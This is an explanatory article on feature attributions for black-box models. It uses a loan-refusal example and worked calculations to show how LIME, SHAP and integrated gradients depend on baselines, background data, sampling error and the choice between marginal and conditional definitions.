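# Approximation and overtrust in explanations of black-box models

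## What a feature attribution is and how it is computed

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to one prediction. People use them to explain models that are too complicated to read. Two families of software tools, SHAP and LIME, produce them for almost any model that takes a row of data and returns a score. The result usually appears as a bar chart with the longest bar at the top.

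Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 52 per cent, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant gets a chart of reasons: debt +18, income +12, length of credit history +2. These add up to 52 when combined with the model's average estimate for other applicants, which is 20 per cent. If the lender reruns the model with other people's debts in place of the applicant's, and leaves the rest of the file alone, the estimate falls by 24 points on average, not 18. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. An applicant who doesn't know which procedure produced the 18 could easily misread it as the amount by which the estimate would fall in that test.

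The lender's model is a black-box model, meaning a trained model that a person cannot read to follow how it gets from input to output. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that even someone who has the code and every parameter may still not see how a prediction came about, because there are so many parameters. The chart is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produced it after training. A linear model needs no such procedure, since it multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, and each product is that feature's contribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) observe in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that even this contribution is relative to a case where the feature's value is zero. Every attribution method needs some way of choosing what to compare a case with.

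An attribution divides up a model's output. It does not predict what would happen if the applicant paid off the debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from causal analysis in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Drawing conclusions about causes from an attribution requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that a model with a hopelessly complicated overall shape may still be close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one input. One can then fit a simple linear model there and read off its coefficients. For a loan file with numeric features, the default procedure that Garreau and von Luxburg analyse runs like this:

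1. LIME cuts each feature into four bins, with a quarter of the reference data in each. The applicant's debt falls, say, in the highest bin.
2. It makes up 5,000 artificial applicants. For each feature it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from inside that bin.
3. The black box scores every artificial applicant.
4. LIME counts the features on which an artificial applicant's bin differs from the real applicant's. The more differences, the smaller the weight, on an exponential scale.
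5. A weighted linear regression predicts the black box's scores from rows of ones and zeros, where a one means "same bin as the real applicant". Its coefficients are the attribution.

In symbols, the last step looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \bigl(f(x_i) - \beta^{\top} z_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the black box's score for artificial applicant $i$, $z_i$ is the row of ones and zeros, and $\pi_i$ is the weight. The second term discourages large coefficients, though with 5,000 samples and the default setting it makes almost no difference.

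Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients behind LIME's bars converge to values for which they give an explicit formula. When all samples count about equally, the formula reduces the coefficient for debt to the average score of the artificial applicants who share the real applicant's debt bin, minus the average score of those who do not. That is worth knowing, but the 18 in the chart measures something else.

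The method is "local" only because its weights pull the fit back towards the real applicant. The artificial applicants are spread over the whole range of the data because the binning comes before the sampling, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes. The common R and Python packages also draw each feature separately. Gruber explains in *LIME and Sampling* that this discards the correlations between features. An artificial applicant may therefore be twenty years old with thirty years of credit history.

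For text, LIME deletes words instead of redrawing numbers, and for images it greys out patches. A text example in Ribeiro and colleagues shows why people wanted such a tool. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. That figure did not reveal a problem, but the explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

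### Shapley values

The 18 in the loan chart is a Shapley value, a quantity that Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of the others, note how much the profit rises when this employee joins, and average the rises. For a model, the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit:

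$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution, the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights this contribution by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are added one at a time in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

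With three features there are eight subsets. In the loan example the model's average estimates are these:

| Features set to the applicant's own values | Average estimated risk (per cent) |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
| history | 22 |
| income | 26 |
| debt | 32 |
| income and history | 28 |
| debt and history | 34 |
| income and debt | 50 |
| all three | 52 |

Debt adds 12 points when it comes first, 24 when it follows only income, 12 when it follows only history, and 24 when it comes last. In a random order, it has a one-third chance of coming first, a one-third chance of coming last, and a one-sixth chance of each middle case, so its Shapley value is 4 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 18. The 24-point fall from the rerun is only the last of these four contributions. This model treats heavy debt as worse when income is low, which accounts for an extra 12 points that belong to neither feature alone and that the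 formula splits equally between debt and income.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula, and the name now covers a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for model predictions. Others had already applied Shapley values to predictions, but Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three requirements together. The numbers plus the starting value (here 20) must sum to the prediction. A missing feature must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions grow or stay the same, that feature's number must not fall.

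The theorem takes $v$ as given, but for a model, somebody has to define it. A company can open with half its staff away, but most models cannot run with the debt field blank, so somebody has to decide what "absent" means. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) divides the usual methods into those that replace the missing feature with one fixed value and those that average over a distribution of values. Averaging has two main versions. The marginal version takes replacement values from a set of other applicants, called the background data, and ignores what is already known about this applicant. The conditional version uses only values that fit with the known features, so an applicant with a high income gets the kinds of debt that people with high incomes have. When features are correlated, the two versions give different Shapley values.

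### From the formula to a number

Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Three features make 8 subsets, ten make 1,024, twenty just over a million, and thirty over a billion. The calculation also averages over the background data for every subset. With 100 background rows, an exact calculation for twenty features takes more than 100 million runs of the model to explain one refused loan. Sarpong and Commey judge exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond twenty features.

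KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, samples instead. It draws a limited number of subsets. For each one it builds hybrid applicants, who have the real applicant's values for the features in the subset and a background row's values for the rest. It runs the model on all the hybrids and averages the scores. Then it fits a linear regression to these averages, with a one for each present feature and a zero for each absent one, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. This is very close to LIME. The important difference is in the weights. LIME's are a matter of judgement, whereas Lundberg and Lee derived the one weighting that makes the regression return Shapley values:

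$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The smallest and largest subsets get the most weight. With ten features, a subset of one counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, so the method instead requires the attributions to add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the background average. The regression gives the exact Shapley values for the chosen background data if it uses every subset, but only an approximation that varies somewhat with the draw if it uses a sample.

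Tree models allow a shortcut. A decision tree sends each input down a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf with a fixed output, so an algorithm can track what share of all subsets would reach each leaf without trying the subsets one by one. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used this to reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 input features, in 0.08 seconds. Variants of TreeSHAP differ in which Shapley values they compute. According to Chen and colleagues, interventional TreeSHAP calculates marginal Shapley values exactly for a given set of background rows, while path-dependent TreeSHAP gives biased estimates of conditional values, based on the number of training examples that went down each branch.

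### Gradient methods

For neural networks, an attribution method that takes less computation uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculated the derivative of an image classifier's score for one class with respect to every pixel, which takes only one backward pass through the network. A picture of the sizes of these derivatives is called a saliency map. It shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed very slightly, which can differ greatly from how much each pixel contributed to the score. If the score has levelled off, the gradient is zero even for a feature that was solely responsible for raising it.

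Integrated gradients deal with the levelling-off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal. They move in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$ and add up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

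The attributions then sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum. The inventors found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly the right total. The baseline serves the same purpose as background data in SHAP. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. For photographs, the standard choice is a black image, but it is much less clear what an uninformative input would be for a loan applicant.

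### Terms for judging an attribution

The estimand is the quantity that a method is defined to compute. The estimate is the number that a finite computation returns, and the approximation error is the difference between the two. More samples shrink the approximation error but do not change the estimand. Lundberg and Lee, for example, define SHAP values with conditional averages, then assume in KernelSHAP that features are independent to make the calculation manageable. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) compare the quantity that each method proposes with the one its algorithm approximates. The two differ for KernelSHAP, and more computing time does not remove that difference.

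Two methods can also disagree when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to explain. Integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to the first input, while the Shapley calculation assigns half to each. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

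An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone recomputes it, alters the input slightly or retrains the model. Stability is easy to mistake for correctness. Path-dependent TreeSHAP involves no random sampling, so it returns the same numbers on every run, but those numbers are biased estimates of conditional Shapley values. Estimates from randomly sampled feature orders vary from run to run but are right on average. Retraining can also change an explanation, because many models can have nearly equal accuracy while using the features differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. If the lender retrains its model and the debt bar shrinks, the old and new charts may each be correct for the model they explain.

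Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the same definitions. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two qualities in explanations that language models wrote, though in a small sample. But looking at an explanation tests only its plausibility, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a person who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

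An explanation that helps people make better decisions is not necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

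In a small study, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online workers a simple tree in which fever and cough together raised a disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. This is fair evidence about which division of credit seems natural to people who can see the whole model, but the loan applicant sees only the chart.

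Overtrust is more confidence in an explanation or a model than its reliability warrants. Overreliance is the act of accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A loan officer who takes the 18 for an exact measurement overtrusts the chart, even if the refusal was right. An officer who approves a mistaken refusal because it is late on a Friday overrelies on the model, perhaps without looking at the chart. Experimenters usually measure overtrust through overreliance, because they can plant wrong predictions and count how many people accept them.

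## How definitions and sampling choices determine the numbers

The 18 points for debt in the lender's chart could mislead a reader because of approximation error, or because they estimate a different quantity from the one the reader has in mind, and the reader can't tell which from the chart alone.

In a survey of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five choices that fix the target:

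| Choice | What it settles | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | what the case is compared with | integrated gradients |
| Path | the route from the reference to the case | integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME |
| Conservation rule | what total a network must preserve from layer to layer | layer-wise relevance propagation |

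Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a neural network's output and passes it back through the layers to the inputs, keeping the total constant. The other four choices affect the methods described above, and examples small enough to work by hand show how much each can change the numbers.

### Baselines and paths

Take a model that multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and explain its output of 1 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), neither input achieves anything alone. If $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ does, the output stays at 0, and if it goes afterwards, the output rises by 1. The average is 0.5, and the same holds for $x_2$. Integrated gradients agree. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each input equals the current value of the other, so each receives

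$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the baseline is (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value, so its attribution is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 1. Sarpong and Commey use this example to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong. With baseline (0, 0), the attributions divide up $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, and with baseline (1, 0), they divide up $f(1,1) - f(1,0)$. Both differences equal 1, so a reader cannot tell from the totals that the baseline has changed.

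An input that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero. If the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients give no attribution to a black pixel, even where the model relies on a dark patch. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest using this property to explain decisions such as a refused loan. They would choose a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that all the attribution goes to things the applicant can change. That makes sense for advising the applicant, but age would then get zero however heavily the model penalised it, so the attributions would not show an auditor whether the model discriminates by age.

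The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. If the baseline stays at (0, 0) but $x_1$ rises to 1 before $x_2$ changes, the output moves only during the second stage, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets it all. Every path between the same two points gives the same total, and only the split changes. A Shapley value averages over the paths that switch one feature at a time, while integrated gradients follow the straight line. The two methods agree for the product but not for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), where the total is 216. Integrated gradients assign 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs. The Shapley calculation gives $x_1$ the average of 125 and 215, which is 170, and leaves 46 for $x_2$.

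### The comparison group

SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with background data. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that a marginal Shapley value is then the average of one-to-one comparisons with each background row. The choice of rows therefore determines whom the applicant is compared with.

They tested this on a model of loan defaults at Lending Club, a lending company. The model gave one high-income borrower a risk of 0.28, and the cut-off, which let through only 15 per cent of applications, meant a refusal. They explained the score once against all applicants and once against accepted applicants:

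| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Three of the five features seem to have played no part when the refused applicant is compared with all applicants, most of whom the cut-off would also refuse. Those three features account for about a third of the gap when the comparison is only with people who got loans. A refused applicant who wants to know why others succeeded needs this second comparison, shown in the right-hand column, but a default setting that samples from the whole dataset produces the left-hand column.

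Artificial backgrounds can distort attributions far more. Merrick and Taly explained one person's result from a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. When they drew replacement values uniformly from each feature's whole range, as one older method does, capital gains received nearly all the attribution, −0.79. With real people as the background, capital gains received −0.03. The person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90 per cent of the dataset. A uniform draw almost never lands exactly on zero, so the first explanation compared this person with artificial people who almost all had capital gains.

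The size of a bar also depends on how common a value is in the background. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model recommends every man and no woman. If 90 per cent of the background rows are men, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0.10, because the average recommendation is 0.90. With equal numbers of men and women, it gets 0.50. The model uses only sex in both cases, so a small bar is no evidence that a feature matters little to the model.

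Averaging can hide a feature's influence. In one model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day received an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60 per cent of the single-row comparisons. Its attribution was positive against some rows and negative against others, and these nearly cancelled in the average. More samples would make the average more precise but would not reveal the cancellation.

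### Absent features

Conditional Shapley values require the replacement values to fit with the known ones, whereas marginal Shapley values do not. Many papers call these observational and interventional Shapley values, respectively. The difference is easiest to see when one feature duplicates another, as in an example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019).

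Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, and both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. In the marginal version, $x_1$ is still drawn at random when $x_2$ is fixed at 1, so the average stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the average rises to 1. The exact marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5, the mean of its contributions when it comes first (0.5) and second (0.5), and the value of $x_2$ is 0. In the conditional version, $x_1$ contributes 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and so does $x_2$, so each has an exact Shapley value of 0.25.

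Janzing and colleagues explain why this is consistent with the rule that a player who never contributes gets a Shapley value of zero. The rule applies to the table of averages, which is the game that Shapley's formula divides up. In the conditional column, learning $x_2$ changes the average, so $x_2$ contributes to that game even though changing $x_2$ never changes the output of $f$.

The same gap weakens the uniqueness argument for SHAP. Shapley values are unique only for a given game, and Sundararajan and Najmi list several games used to explain the same prediction. In their preprint, they wrote that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless", which they softened to "inapplicable" in the version published in 2020.

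They also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's theorem. Its three requirements are not enough to single out the Shapley values. In the loan example, adding the features in one fixed order (history, income, debt) and crediting each with the change it makes gives 2, 6 and 24. These credits add up to the right total and meet the other two requirements, but the Shapley values are 2, 12 and 18. The theorem needs a fourth requirement, symmetry, under which features that contribute equally must get equal credit. Lundberg and Lee had thought that symmetry followed from the other three.

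### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one. They distinguish a fact about a person from the number someone enters in the model. An applicant's actual debt may be related to their income, but changing the entry in the debt field does not change the entry in the income field. To find the effect of one entry on the output, one should set it and let the others vary as they usually do, which gives the marginal average. This requires no theory of how debt and income affect each other in the world. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut of treating features as independent gives the right quantity by accident, and Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from trying to improve it.

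Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are true to the model because they can credit only features the model uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. The paper includes an experiment to support each choice.

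For the model side, the researchers trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the dataset average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weaker support than it seems, because the test strongly favored that ranking. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score moves when the feature is set to the average.

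One study used gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. It fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want the conditional ranking, because the model's choice within a correlated group may be arbitrary. But the study also found that an elastic net, a linear model that keeps correlated features together, spreads credit among them without conditional values. Changing the model can therefore provide much of the same benefit while keeping marginal values.

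Each version faces a serious objection. The objection to conditional values is that they credit features the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received conditional credit although it was not an input to the model. They suggest that such credit could expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its makers left out. Conditional credit can also hide discrimination. In the removals example, Merrick and Taly consider data in which every good lifter is a man. For a model that hires on sex alone, the conditional attributions for a man who lifts well are then 0.05 for sex and 0.05 for lifting, so the model appears to give equal weight to ability.

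Critics object to marginal values because they depend on how the model treats impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the other two. Redrawing the third feature by itself almost always breaks that relation, so the model scores a row unlike anything in its training data.

The copied-feature example extends to three models, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$, which all give the same output as long as the two inputs are copies. They differ only at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in that case. At (1, 1) their marginal attributions are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), while the conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for all of them. If the two inputs could one day differ, say through a data-entry error, an auditor would want to know which one the model reads. If they cannot, the marginal values distinguish between models that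 nobody could tell apart in use. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) supports the auditor's concern, noting that users and regulators may well care how a model behaves on hypothetical cases outside the real data.

Conditional values also have practical problems. Kumar and colleagues show that they change when someone adds a redundant feature. Suppose the three features in the loan example are independent, so the marginal and conditional values are both 18 for debt, 12 for income and 2 for history. The lender then records monthly pay as well as annual income, but the model ignores the new field. The marginal values stay the same, with 0 for monthly pay. The conditional value of debt rises to 20, because debt adds 24 points when it comes after an income field and 12 when it doesn't, and with two income fields it is more likely to come after at least one. The conditional value of annual income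 falls from 12 to 5, and monthly pay also gets 5, though the model and the applicant are the same.

An analyst also has to estimate the conditional averages, which use a different distribution for every subset of features. The obvious method is to average over the training rows that match the applicant on the known features, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when values are rare. If nobody else has exactly this applicant's income, debt or length of history, then any one of these values identifies the applicant, and whichever feature is added first gets the full 32 points. Averaged over all orders, each feature gets 32/3, or about 10.7, regardless of how the model uses it. Tiny random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Counting nearby rows as matches helps, but in their diabetes example the attributions changed with how near a row had to be, and they found no clear way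 to choose that distance.

Researchers have proposed several compromises. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how the features affect each other. In its two-feature linear example, a feature's causal Shapley value equals the marginal value if a common cause explains the correlation between the features, and the conditional value if each feature influences the other. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) relaxes the rule about unused features, so that a feature is guaranteed a value of zero only if it affects neither the model's output nor the input's probability.

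The choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values is still disputed. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as standard and leaves the marginal version aside. For a refused loan, the marginal version is easier to justify because the applicant is asking about this lender's model. But the applicant should know that some comparisons behind the bars may involve people who could not exist.

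### LIME's neighbourhood

LIME has no value function in this sense, but somebody must decide how far from the applicant the artificial applicants may lie. Suppose that a model adds 30 points of risk once debt passes $20,000 and otherwise ignores it, and that the applicant owes $19,000. Fit a straight line to the model's output on debts spread evenly around $19,000, leaving out LIME's bins and weights to keep the arithmetic simple:

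| Range of sampled debts | Fitted slope (points per extra $1,000) |
|---|---|
| $18,500 to $19,500 | 0 |
| $17,000 to $21,000 | 8.4 |
| $9,000 to $29,000 | 2.2 |

The narrow sample doesn't include the step, so debt appears not to matter. The wider samples do include it, and their slopes depend on how much of the flat region on either side they cover. Each of the three lines is the best fit to its own sample, but none shows the 30-point jump just $1,000 away, which the applicant would most want to know about.

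LIME's default bins for numeric data cause a similar problem. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one prediction of a linear model with ten features, using four bins per feature and then five. With five bins, all the coefficients dropped to nearly zero, both in their formula and in 100 repeated runs. This can happen because LIME compares the average score inside the input's bin with the average outside it. If a feature is spread evenly and the input falls in the middle one of five bins, the high and low values outside cancel, and the two averages are equal. With four bins, there is no middle bin. Changing the number of bins could therefore make a feature with a strong effect appear to have none.

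The width of the weighting also matters, at least in some versions of LIME. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses a simplified LIME and found that the width affects the size of the coefficients in complicated ways, so it recommends not reading much into their values. Features that the model ignores still got coefficients near zero, so in that setting LIME was better at showing which features mattered than how much they mattered.

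For images, where LIME greys out patches at random, the default width also makes estimation difficult. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, calculated the weights for an image with 20 patches. A typical sample, with half the patches missing, has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A sample with one missing patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and the chance of drawing a sample with at most one missing patch is about 2 in 100,000. Almost every sample therefore has negligible weight, so the term that discourages large coefficients, which hardly matters in the default setting for tables, dominates and shrinks the explanation towards zero. Tan and colleagues show that sampling near the original image from the start converges to the same limit with far fewer samples. This solves the estimation problem, but the user must still choose the width and whether to replace patches with grey, black or a blur.

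### Sampling error

Suppose that the lender has settled every question of definition and uses marginal Shapley values with all past applicants as the background. Running the model on every past applicant would take too long, so the software draws a sample. Since the attribution is an average over background rows, ordinary statistics give its error. If the contributions have a standard deviation of $s$ from row to row, then the average over $n$ independently drawn rows has a standard error of

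$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Readers of a sorted chart mostly care about which bar is longer, and sampling error can reverse the order. In an invented example, two features' contributions differ by 0.01 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across rows. With a sample of 100 rows, the standard error is 0.2/10 = 0.02, twice the true difference. If the error is normally distributed, the chart shows the two features in the wrong order about 31 per cent of the time.

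| Background rows | Standard error | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 2% |

Halving the error takes four times as many rows and model runs. With the same spread, two bars whose true lengths differ by 0.1 would almost never appear in the wrong order, even with 100 rows. Sampling error is therefore mainly a problem for bars of similar length. A chart can identify the longest bar correctly even when the order of the next three is unreliable.

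These numbers are invented, but 100 rows is realistic. Merrick and Taly noted in 2019 that the official KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 100 to match the official tutorials. In the bicycle-rental model, 100 rows gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Anyone who saw only the −10 would have believed that the hour reduced the prediction, when its average effect was slightly positive. Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning SHAP with a new sample can change even which feature ranks first.

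Some users use K-means clustering to condense the background data into a few cluster centres instead of drawing rows at random. The results then vary less between runs. But as Hwang and colleagues point out, the calculation then estimates the Shapley values for the condensed background, which may differ from those for the real applicants. Comparing repeated runs would not reveal such a difference.

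KernelSHAP adds another source of error when it samples only some feature subsets. Merrick and Taly's formula can cover both sources if the method samples feature orders at random and independently of the background rows. One then computes an estimate for each row and measures how much the estimates vary.

### Why the output looks exact

A careful loan officer might check the chart by adding 18, 12 and 2 to the starting value of 20. The total matches the prediction of 52, so the parts seem right.

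For KernelSHAP, this check is almost worthless as evidence of accuracy, because the method forces the values to add up to the correct total whatever sample it draws. Suppose a poor sample of subsets produces 11 for debt, 20 for income and 1 for history. These values also add up to 32, but income now ranks first in the chart. The constraint ensures only that the errors cancel. If debt is 7 points too low, the other features are together 7 points too high.

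The check also cannot detect a poor background sample. It would pass even with a single background row, because the software calculates both the starting value and the bars from the same sample. If the sample's average risk is 26, the chart starts at 26, the bars add up to 26, and the total is still 52.

Checking the sum of the attributions is more informative for integrated gradients, because the numerical approximation doesn't guarantee a correct total. If the sum is far off, the approximation used too few steps along the path. But a correct total doesn't show that the baseline was sensible. In the earlier example of the model $x_1 x_2$, both baselines gave a total of 1.

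The chart's layout also makes the numbers look precise. Software can print 0.1837 and 0.1821 to four decimals whether it used 50 background rows or 50,000, and sorting the bars ranks one feature above the other even if their order is due to chance.

A confidence interval would show the size of the sampling error, and Merrick and Taly show that computing one takes no further runs of the model if the software keeps the result for each background row. In the illustration above, the interval for the difference between the two features would run from about −0.03 to 0.05 with 100 rows. It includes 0, so 100 rows are too few to rank the features. But the interval would not account for the choice between a marginal and a conditional definition. For the copied feature $x_2$, the marginal estimate converges to 0 and the conditional estimate to 0.25, and with enough samples each interval would exclude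 the other value.

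## Mathematical proofs about what attributions cannot guarantee

With enough computing time, a lender could calculate the 18 points for debt exactly. The applicant and the auditor might then conclude that slightly more debt would have raised the risk, that features with short bars did not matter, or that debt matters more than income. Researchers have proved that even exact attributions do not support these conclusions in general. The proofs hold only under certain conditions, which people who cite them often leave out.

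### Small changes to one feature

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model responds to small changes in one feature. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the background average. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the number it would get if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

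In an invented example, three models predict risk from debt alone. The applicant owes $25,000, and the two people in the background owe $10,000 and $40,000. Completeness then requires each model's attribution for debt to equal the applicant's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk of the two background people.

| Debt | Risk in model A (per cent) | Risk in model B (per cent) | Risk in model C (per cent) |
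|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| $24,000 | 29 | 31 | 29 |
| $25,000 (applicant) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $26,000 | 31 | 29 | 31 |
| $40,000 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| **Attribution for debt** | **+10** | **+10** | **−10** |

Debt has an attribution of +10 in both models A and B, but an additional $1,000 of debt raises the risk in A and lowers it in B. Models A and C make the same predictions for this applicant and anyone with similar debts, but their attributions for debt have opposite signs. An applicant who sees only "+10" cannot tell whether paying off a little debt would help.

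The general proof works the same way. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant and changes it elsewhere until the background average produces whatever attribution is wanted. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the possible models include some that ignore all features but one. The proof requires some of the background to lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and the class of models to be rich enough to contain the altered versions, as moderately sized neural networks are. The class of linear models is too limited for the proof to apply, and for them the common methods do recover how the output responds.

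Bilodeau and colleagues summarise the theorem by comparing attributions with random guessing, in a worst-case sense. Take any rule for deciding from the attribution whether risk rises or falls with debt. Let $p$ be the rule's chance of a correct answer on the rising model that it handles worst, and $q$ its chance on the falling model that it handles worst. The theorem is that

$$p + q \le 1,$$

and a coin toss already achieves a total of 1. A rule that failed on a single contrived model and worked on all the others would have a worst case of zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that attributions mislead people about half of the models that lenders actually train.

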